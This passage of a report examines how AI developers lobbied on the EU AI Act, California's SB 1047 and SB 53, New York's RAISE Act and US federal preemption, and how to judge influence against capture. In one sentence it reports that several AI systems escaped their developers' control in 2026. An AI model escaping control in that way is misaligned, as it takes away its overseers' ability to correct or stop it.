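These numbers measure how widely the experts shared a view, not how much each channel changed policy. Fifteen people can agree that companies try to set the agenda without any of them knowing what officials would have done otherwise. The list may also have prompted some answers. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Such employees might have given a different account, though they would have had a stake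 in the question.

The ranking is also at least partly out of date, because it placed donations low in early 2024, before AI companies and investors put more than $180 million into the 2026 elections. Information overload may have scored low because American agencies had few AI regulations under way that could be flooded with comments.

Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They worried more that lobbying would produce weak rules, or none, than that large developers would use strict rules to shut out competitors. Only three discussed the second possibility, and one dismissed it, arguing that billion-dollar training runs already keep newcomers out.

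### Why money often fails

Studies of American politics generally do not find that the side with more money wins most of the time, as one would expect if donations and connections were so useful. "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" is a 2003 review of the research on campaign money by the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder. According to Kalla and Broockman's summary of the review, more than 75% of that research was inconclusive or reached opposite conclusions. Government decisions are worth many billions of dollars to companies, so if donations reliably bought those decisions, companies should be giving far more.

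*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed lobbying campaigns on 98 policy issues in Washington. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

These findings are compatible with the experiment on donors because Kalla and Broockman measured who came to a meeting, while Baumgartner and colleagues measured what happened to policy. Policy also depends on elections, public opinion, party leaders and other lobbyists, so a donor can get a meeting without getting the policy they want.

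Lobbying by one side can also cancel out lobbying by the other. If a developer and a campaign group each persuade three legislators, the law may stay the same even though both campaigns worked. A study of the outcome would find no effect of lobbying, even though either side would have lost if it had stopped lobbying.

It also matters who wanted change. A few people in Washington can block a law that needs the agreement of many to pass, so when a campaign to change policy fails, its opponents have often succeeded. A developer that wants no new AI law can win when Congress does nothing, yet that outcome may look like evidence that lobbying is ineffective.

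Kalla and Broockman describe a further problem with comparing donors and outcomes. If companies give to legislators who already agree with them, donations will seem to buy votes even when they have no effect. But donations can seem useless even when they work if companies give to legislators whose support is uncertain and ignore those already on their side. Without something like random assignment, a researcher often cannot tell which distortion is larger.

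Research on the formal comments that companies send to US agencies is similarly mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Some studies found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. But an analysis of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, perhaps to protect the rule against a court challenge. An agency's long reply to a company is therefore poor evidence that the company got its way.

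Lobbying sometimes affects policy, and not only through spending. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013) studied bills in Congress to suspend tariffs on specific imports between 1999 and 2006. A suspension was significantly less likely when more American producers of competing goods said they opposed it, even after the economists controlled for lobbying spending. They concluded that the firms' objections contained useful information. Tariff suspensions are narrow decisions that few voters follow, so objections may not carry the same weight in a public fight over AI safety.

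### Measuring how far a law moved

General studies of lobbying cannot show whether it changed a particular AI law. One way to begin is to compare what a company asked for with what it got, which researchers call preference attainment.

Imagine a scale of strictness from 0 to 100, where 0 means no obligations at all. A draft AI law stands at 80. A developer wants it at 20, and the final law ends at 50. The developer asked for a move of 60 points and got 30:

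(80 − 50) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.5

The law therefore moved half the distance the developer wanted. By the same calculation, a campaign group that wanted the law at 100 scores −1.5, because the law started 20 points from the group's goal and moved 30 points further away.

The developer's score of 0.5 does not measure its influence, because that would require knowing how the law would have turned out without its lobbying. The table gives four possibilities, all of which fit the same draft, demand and final law.

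| Where the law would have ended without the developer's lobbying | What the lobbying did |
|---|---|
| 90, because campaign groups were winning support for a stricter law | Made the law 40 points looser |
| 80, because nobody else was seeking a change | Made it 30 points looser |
| 50, because a group of legislators already thought the draft too strict | Nothing |
| 40, because the lobbying annoyed legislators who had favoured a looser law | Made it 10 points stricter |

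A second developer that also wanted 20 but never contacted a legislator would get the same score of 0.5 through luck rather than influence.

The score also depends on whether the developer is honest about what it wants, since negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get. If the developer had publicly demanded 0, it would have got 30 of the 80 points it asked for, or 37.5%. If it was privately content with 50 all along, it got everything it wanted.

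The choice of starting point can also hide influence. Suppose officials had planned a law at 95, and the developer privately persuaded them to publish the draft at 80. The developer got 45 of the 75 points it wanted, or 60%, measured from 95. A researcher who started with the published draft would miss the first 15 of those 45 points. Preference attainment is therefore bad at detecting agenda-setting, the channel that Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned most.

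Finally, someone has to rate how strict the law is. A bill might gain ten reporting duties but lose the one clause that let victims sue, and two careful researchers could disagree about whether it had become stricter. Scoring each clause separately and publishing the reasons is usually safer, because readers can then see which judgements produce the result.

Preference attainment is still useful. It requires researchers to write down who wanted what, and it can expose exaggerated claims. If a law contains almost nothing a company asked for, the claim that the company dictated it is hard to defend.

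### Tracing a change to its cause

To find out why the law changed, a researcher can use process tracing, which means reconstructing the steps between the lobbyists' demand and the decision. At each step, the researcher asks what evidence should exist if lobbying caused the change, and what should exist if something else did.

Suppose most of the fall from 80 to 50 came from one new clause that exempts smaller models. The researcher would collect every dated draft, the developer's letters, records of meetings, and the requests of everyone else with an interest in the bill. If the exemption was already in a draft before the developer first raised it, the developer's request did not put it there. If it appeared two weeks after the request, the request could have led to it, but a trade association or a senator may have asked for the same thing.

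Shared wording can help show whether lobbying changed a policy. If the clause repeats an unusual phrase from the developer's letter, the drafter probably took it from there. But the legislators may have already decided on an exemption and borrowed only the wording. An email in which the drafter tells a colleague that she would have kept the stricter version without the developer's evidence would be a much stronger sign of influence. It still wouldn't show whether that evidence was sound or whether she was right to change her mind.

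Such emails are rare, and participants' accounts can be biased. A lobbyist who wants to impress a client has a reason to claim credit, and a legislator has a reason to deny that a company changed their vote. Phone calls may leave no record. Finding no evidence therefore counts against the lobbying explanation only if lobbying that changed the policy would probably have left evidence that survived.

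Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the regulator satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and would come to share the railways' views. The letter contains only one interested observer's prediction, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture. Finding out whether the regulator did side with the railways requires examining its decisions.

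### What it takes to prove capture

Influence is easier to show than capture, because a company can change a law for the better. Carpenter and Moss say that anyone who claims capture should do three things:

- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that public interest and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move

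In the example of the AI law, a complete record connecting the developer's letter to the exemption would establish action and probably intent, but it would not show that a law at 50 was worse for the public than one at 80. If the stricter draft would have required tests that nobody knew how to run, for example, the developer would have influenced the law without capturing it.

People who skip these steps often reason backwards from who benefits. Stigler encouraged this by arguing that one should infer a law's real purpose from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, saw the problem with this reasoning. Every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them, along with organisations that represent them.

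Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on cotton dust in textile factories. Once the large firms had met the limits, they stopped asking for changes. The economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they now valued the rule because newcomers would have to pay for the same equipment. That is possible, but the firms may also have stopped because American rules are hard to change, because this one was popular, or out of inertia. Similar explanations may apply when a large AI developer supports a rule it already meets.

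Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, gives other innocent reasons why a policy might match an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing people who depend on the industry, or giving sensible weight to some feature of the firms.

For AI, the first of the three conditions is especially hard to meet. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned preventing harm, but only a few mentioned innovation, fairness or transparency, and those goals can conflict. Two people could agree on every fact about a developer's lobbying and still disagree about whether the result was capture, because one cares most about preventing harm and the other about innovation.

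Some researchers describe the AI industry's influence as regulatory capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps the industry's interference in regulation and calls its influence a growing threat to the rule of law. Such a map can provide much of the evidence of what companies did and intended. The case for capture also depends on how far policy moved as a result and whether that left the public worse off.

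The standard is so demanding that Carpenter and Moss struggle to name an American case that fully meets it. They think the closest is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could enter the market. Witnesses told Congress in 1975 that the board favoured the companies it regulated, and Congress later abolished it. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss think nobody has proven that the airlines' own efforts caused the board to behave as it did.

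## How did developers' demands fare in the main AI laws?

Letters, position papers and successive drafts are public for four disputes over AI law, so readers can compare what developers asked for with what legislators wrote. In Brussels, California and New York, developers got much of what they wanted, although they often disagreed with one another. In Washington, most of the large developers wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but it has repeatedly declined.

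### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, from writing job advertisements to writing computer code. In 2022, EU governments and members of the European Parliament began drafting such rules. Some drafts proposed classing general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have imposed strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

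OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper about these drafts in September 2022. The magazine Time later obtained it through freedom-of-information requests, and Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described its contents. OpenAI accepted that people could put GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to high-risk uses, but denied that the model was high-risk in itself. It asked legislators to:

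- avoid classing all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default
- drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work
- exempt minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions for a person to edit
- let companies update their systems quickly for safety reasons without a lengthy official assessment first

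The Parliament adopted its version of the Act in June 2023. That version did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it no longer contained the amendment OpenAI disliked. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

The Parliament's text closely matches OpenAI's paper, but Microsoft and Google had already asked for the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use rather than on the model's developer. The text was closer to OpenAI's position than the stricter drafts of 2022 were. It was further from that position than the Commission's 2021 draft, because it gave developers of "foundation models" (large models trained on broad data) new duties to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose the use of copyrighted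 material. The release of ChatGPT, two months after OpenAI sent its paper, had made it much harder to avoid having some rules for such models.

OpenAI told Time that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the separate category for foundation models. No published document shows that a drafter changed the text because of OpenAI's paper. The evidence that OpenAI contributed to the change is moderately strong, but it does not show that the change would not have happened without OpenAI.

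The June 2023 text was only the Parliament's position for negotiations with EU governments, though Perrigo calls it final. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed much weaker rules for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no system of sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

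Two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had been pressing their governments for lighter rules. Mistral's head of EU relations was Cédric O, a former French digital minister with access to President Emmanuel Macron. He had also helped to start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, reported these details in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) and later concluded that the two start-ups had been decisive in the negotiations (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024).

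The American companies also lobbied. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of detailed changes. Corporate interests had more access to senior Commission officials than others did, accounting for 78% of the officials' meetings on AI in 2023 by the observatory's count. It had put the share at 86% that November, so the later count presumably includes meetings from the last weeks of the year.

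The three governments did not get self-regulation. The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

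Smaller developers still gained from the final Act, which requires risk reduction only for the most powerful foundation models. The Parliament's version had required it for all of them. The Act also excuses many openly released models from some of the paperwork, which suited Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two other watchdogs complained that the Act largely exempted general-purpose AI. Their complaint is fair for small models but not for the largest ones.

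Mistral probably influenced the French position, given Cédric O's role. But France also wanted a national AI champion and might have defended one without any lobbying.

The dispute then moved to a code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet the new duties. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta condemned the second draft as "regulatory overreach". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. When the Commission published the final version in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

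That same month, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone the Act's main duties by two years. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. But in November it proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws that would delay the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by up to 16 months, to December 2027. The companies would therefore get most of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses and none for general-purpose models. The high-risk delay is weak evidence that AI developers in particular were responsible, because the technical standards were also running late, and Sweden's prime minister and the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had both called for a pause.

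### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of a developer changing a bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and be able to shut the models down.

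In July 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would support California's SB 1047 if the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, changed it. The company objected to creating a state agency for advanced AI and to penalizing developers for inadequate precautions when no harm had occurred. In August, Wiener dropped the agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. He said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, but not all. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

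This is strong evidence of influence, because a dated request came before the change and the bill's author confirmed the connection. It does not show capture, because some of the changes may have improved the bill, and Anthropic was asking to narrow a law that most of its competitors wanted to stop.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the amended bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most powerful models, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, Google and Meta, supported the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also supported it, including some whose employers opposed it.

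Campaign groups also had influence and interests. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for security. A law requiring audits might have brought that company business. After critics pointed this out, Hendrycks said he would give up his stake. By the same standard that applies to developers, the stake created a conflict of interest but did not show that the bill was wrong.

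Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, as its corporate opponents wanted. But his veto message did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's risks to national security, and wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act. His main criticism was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A law that met this objection might have applied to more developers.

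Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may differ from his real ones. He had heard from major employers in his state, but also from opponents of the bill with different interests, including the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The evidence that developers caused the veto is therefore only moderate.

Newsom asked Li and other academics to advise on AI policy, and Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53, which focused on making developers disclose their safety practices. According to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025), bills in several other states moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

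The industry also split over SB 53. Documents cited in Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) show that Anthropic endorsed it, while the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. Chamber of Progress counts Google, Amazon, Apple and Andreessen Horowitz among its members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

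In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It did not ask him to reject SB 53. The final law contains a much narrower version of OpenAI's proposal. It lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of California's incident reports, but signing the EU code does not exempt a company from the state law.

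Wiener also removed a requirement for annual outside audits, which would have started in 2030. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers that had fought SB 1047 ended up with a law that imposed no general duty to prevent catastrophic harm. The law still imposed some AI safety rules, which California would have lacked if the trade associations' opposition had succeeded.

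### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The RAISE Act's sponsors were state senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress became a contest between AI super PACs. Besides requiring disclosure, the bill would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

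Technology trade groups and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic took no formal position, but its co-founder Jack Clark said it was too broad and could threaten smaller companies. Bores replied that he had written the bill to exclude them. It applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models.

In December 2025, according to press reports, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the bill with the text of California's law. The sponsors won back some provisions, and Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in 2026. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

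| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those training models that cost over $100 million | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those that spent over $100 million on training | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Have a safety plan and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
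| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of computing power for training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90% and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. They kept the 72-hour deadline and added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result while asking for a federal law.

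The industry had lobbied for a weaker law and got one, but Hochul had other reasons to copy California. She said she wanted the two states to share a standard, which would also be easier to defend against federal interference. Eight days before she announced the agreement, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The timing therefore fits at least three explanations: lobbying in Albany, California's example and pressure from Washington. Developers may also have had influence through California and Washington, since they had helped to shape SB 53 and had asked Trump to stop state regulation. There is moderate evidence that the industry as a whole had influence, but little of it points to a particular developer. Letters between Hochul's office and the companies, and the dated drafts, could show who proposed each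 change.

### The attempt to override state laws

In US law, preemption is when an act of Congress overrides state laws on the same subject. The AI industry argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). States that want to regulate AI reply that Congress has passed no general AI safety law to replace theirs.

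The idea gained support in Congress in December 2024, when a House task force on AI co-chaired by the Republican Jay Obernolte recommended studying it. According to the Revolving Door Project, an industry group founded by companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the report. That praise does not show that the industry wrote it.

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also wanted federal rules to replace state rules for the most advanced models. But Meyer (2025) observed in Fortune that the companies' submissions differed considerably. Anthropic did not ask the government to override state laws.

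In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. AI companies had pushed for the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Senate rules limit such bills to budget matters, so a Senate committee rewrote the ban as a condition of federal broadband funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported.

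Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, as did 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. Many of these officials were defending laws on subjects other than catastrophic risk, such as child safety and fraud. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Preemption was probably less unpopular than the vote suggests, because supporters had little reason to vote for it once they knew they would lose. Ted Cruz, who had promoted the ban, voted to remove it. Even so, the industry lost to a coalition that had spent far less on AI lobbying.

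OpenAI, Meta and Google kept pressing Congress and the White House, Bloomberg Government reported in August. Republicans tried again in November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, from Broadband Breakfast, reports two failed attempts to put preemption into legislation that year.

Trump's executive order followed in December and also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Campaign Legal Center argues that the AI industry's donations to Trump's inauguration and other causes had already brought it clear policy benefits. The order did suit most of the donors. But Trump's advisers also opposed AI regulation on principle, and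 Anthropic opposed the order, so the evidence that donations produced it is suggestive at best.

In June 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise draft that combined transparency duties and outside audits with a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, said the draft would give OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic more power. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock wrote that it was the best federal framework yet but would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption.

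The sponsors narrowed the June draft before introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the Act would have overridden state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, attributes the change to seven weeks of feedback. It quotes ten supporters from think tanks and campaign groups, some of whom had criticised the June draft, and no AI developer. The evidence that these critics influenced the bill is better than most of the evidence about developers, because the sponsor's office acknowledges their influence.

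TechNet responded to the new bill by praising the June draft as "a constructive starting point". Many Democrats still rejected any preemption, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In November, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that set a minimum national standard and let states go further.

Three major bills on advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in how they would control developers:

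- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models, and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent checkers, but a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

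All three bills now omit preemption, a demand that began as a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws. None of the bills is law, and a later compromise with Republicans could restore preemption.

Developers' lobbying does not explain that retreat. Concern about AI had grown since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock describes a marked change in the Trump administration's attitude after the announcement. Concern grew further over the summer, after several incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control.

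### When developers ask for rules

Developers have also lost when they asked for regulation. In September 2026, the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed their warnings as part of a "SICK conspiracy". According to Semafor, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that month that Congress should act before it adjourned, even if the policy was imperfect.

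Companies may support such rules because they think the rules are right. Explaining its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic said that it already published safety frameworks, but that without a law, competition could tempt developers to weaken them. Employees have asked for rules too. In July 2026, more than 1,300 staff of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. According to the Office of Congressman Whitesides, the sponsors of a bill to monitor such research say it responds directly to the statement.

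Others suspect that developers want to protect their own position. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a public statement from November 2026 in which critics with otherwise very different views accused the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Hendrycks, who signed the statement, has also advised xAI, so he is not a disinterested critic.

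The state laws give little support to the theory that developers wanted to shut out start-ups. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic and excludes almost all newcomers. Anthropic could still spend less to comply with a rule it already follows than a large rival with weaker safety practices would. That would give it an advantage over companies such as Meta and xAI, even if its stated reason is sincere.

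A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to legislators leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, then compared it with the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Both would have required outside evaluators and overridden state laws on advanced AI, but Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them.

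Under the draft, the department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model. The court would have given no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

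These terms would have protected Anthropic from the government more than from new competitors. If Congress had adopted them against the public interest because of Anthropic's lobbying, that would resemble what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The draft was also stronger than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on automated AI research. Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary treatment after its dispute with the Pentagon. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption language was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

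Anthropic may have had some power to delay legislation too. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report that disagreements with the company had held up a Senate bill from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The report relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic wanted a stricter or looser bill.

OpenAI has changed its public position on regulation. It opposed strict duties for its own models in a paper to EU officials, but in May 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency to license the most powerful models. By 2026, OpenAI was proposing federal checks on new models by private assessors, along with liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI stated the liability proposal only as a single principle. A company can support regulation in general without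 committing to specific rules, so its proposed wording is better evidence of what it wants.

| Dispute | What developers wanted | What they got | Evidence of their influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft: no high-risk label by default. Mistral: lighter rules | No such label, and lighter duties for smaller models, but binding rules for all | Moderate for the 2022–23 changes; weak for the proposed delays |
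| SB 1047 and SB 53 | Anthropic: a narrower SB 1047, then SB 53. OpenAI, Google and Meta: no SB 1047 | Amendments, a veto, then a law based on disclosure | Strong for the amendments; moderate for the veto |
| RAISE Act | Trade groups and investors: no law, or a weaker one | Lower fines and no ban on releasing dangerous models | Moderate for the industry; weak for any one developer |
| Overriding state laws | OpenAI, Google and Meta: federal rules in place of state ones. Anthropic: no ten-year ban, but later a narrower override | An executive order, but no law from Congress | Strong that they asked; suggestive for the order |

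## How does company evidence differ from other evidence?

When US agencies ask for evidence about AI, businesses cite much less of it than universities and campaign groups do. Their evidence can still be right, and it may be the only evidence available about a company's own models. But in medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of studies, company-funded research favours the company's product more often than other research does, even when its methods look sound. Researchers have not measured this for AI safety on anything like the same scale.

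### What businesses put in public comments

Tran and colleagues examined the evidence in public comments that people and organisations sent to US agencies. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for dockets on AI, which are the files agencies open for proposed rules or requests for information. They kept 40 dockets to which an agency had later responded, for example with guidance or a report. These had drawn 13,698 comments. Removing comments shorter than two pages and near-identical ones from mass campaigns left 2,664.

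A language model then extracted the citations from each comment. To check the results, the researchers marked up 101 comments by hand. Of the sentences, links and references that the model extracted, 80% to 82% were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of those present. These errors would distort a comparison between groups of commenters only if they were more common for some groups than for others. The final count was 26,540 citations, more than half of them to websites.

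Long comments contain more citations than short ones, so the researchers used a regression that compares comments of equal length and accounts for differences between dockets and between organisations. The last column of the table applies the regression's ratios to a comment of typical length, in which a business would cite about four sources.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | 95% confidence interval | Citations in a typical comment |
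|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | n/a | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |

The gap was widest for scientific research, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited research no more often than businesses, but they cited legal sources more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write from experience and leave the legal argument to their associations.

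Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

When businesses did cite their own research papers, 64.1% of those citations were to preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The figure was 48.6% for civil society organisations and 38.5% for universities. A regulator may therefore be relying on company research that no independent reviewer has checked. This finding is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis of only 117 business self-citations, and a few companies that publish a lot could account for most of them. Preprints are also normal in AI research, and 43.5% of those cited by all commenters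 later passed peer review.

These results count against a simple version of information capture, in which companies win by overwhelming officials with technical references. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone work this way. But Wagner was concerned about the total amount of material, and comparing equally long comments leaves out differences in length. Businesses also filed more comments than any other group, 709 of the 2,664.

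Citations are also a poor measure of technical information. A developer that describes its own unpublished test results may cite no sources, and an official would find those results harder to check than cited research. In the study, "business" means any company that commented, including firms that only use AI, so the average may not describe OpenAI or Google.

The researchers also could not test whether the evidence commenters supplied had any effect, because many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation. In a survey they describe, former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which companies are well placed to provide. Companies can also make strong arguments in private meetings, which leave no list of sources to count.

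### How money can tilt honest research

A funder can change what the public learns from research without anyone falsifying a result, often starting with the choice of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40% examined lack of exercise as a cause of poor health and only 10% examined highly processed food. Even if every project was sound, together they would have taught readers more about exercise than about the sponsors' products.

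The choice of comparison matters too. According to the same article, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. A drug can do well in all of these comparisons and still be worse than a competitor's. Similarly, an AI developer could compare a new model only with its own previous one.

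Researchers then decide which outcomes to report and whether to publish. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* cites studies that link financial conflicts to selective reporting of outcomes, failure to publish completed trials, and conclusions that the results do not support.

Suppose an AI developer tests a safety filter in five ways and finds that it cuts harmful answers by 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, an average of 30%. If the developer publishes only the two best results, readers will see an average of 45%. Both published tests were honest, so a reviewer who checked them would find nothing wrong.

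### The evidence from medicine

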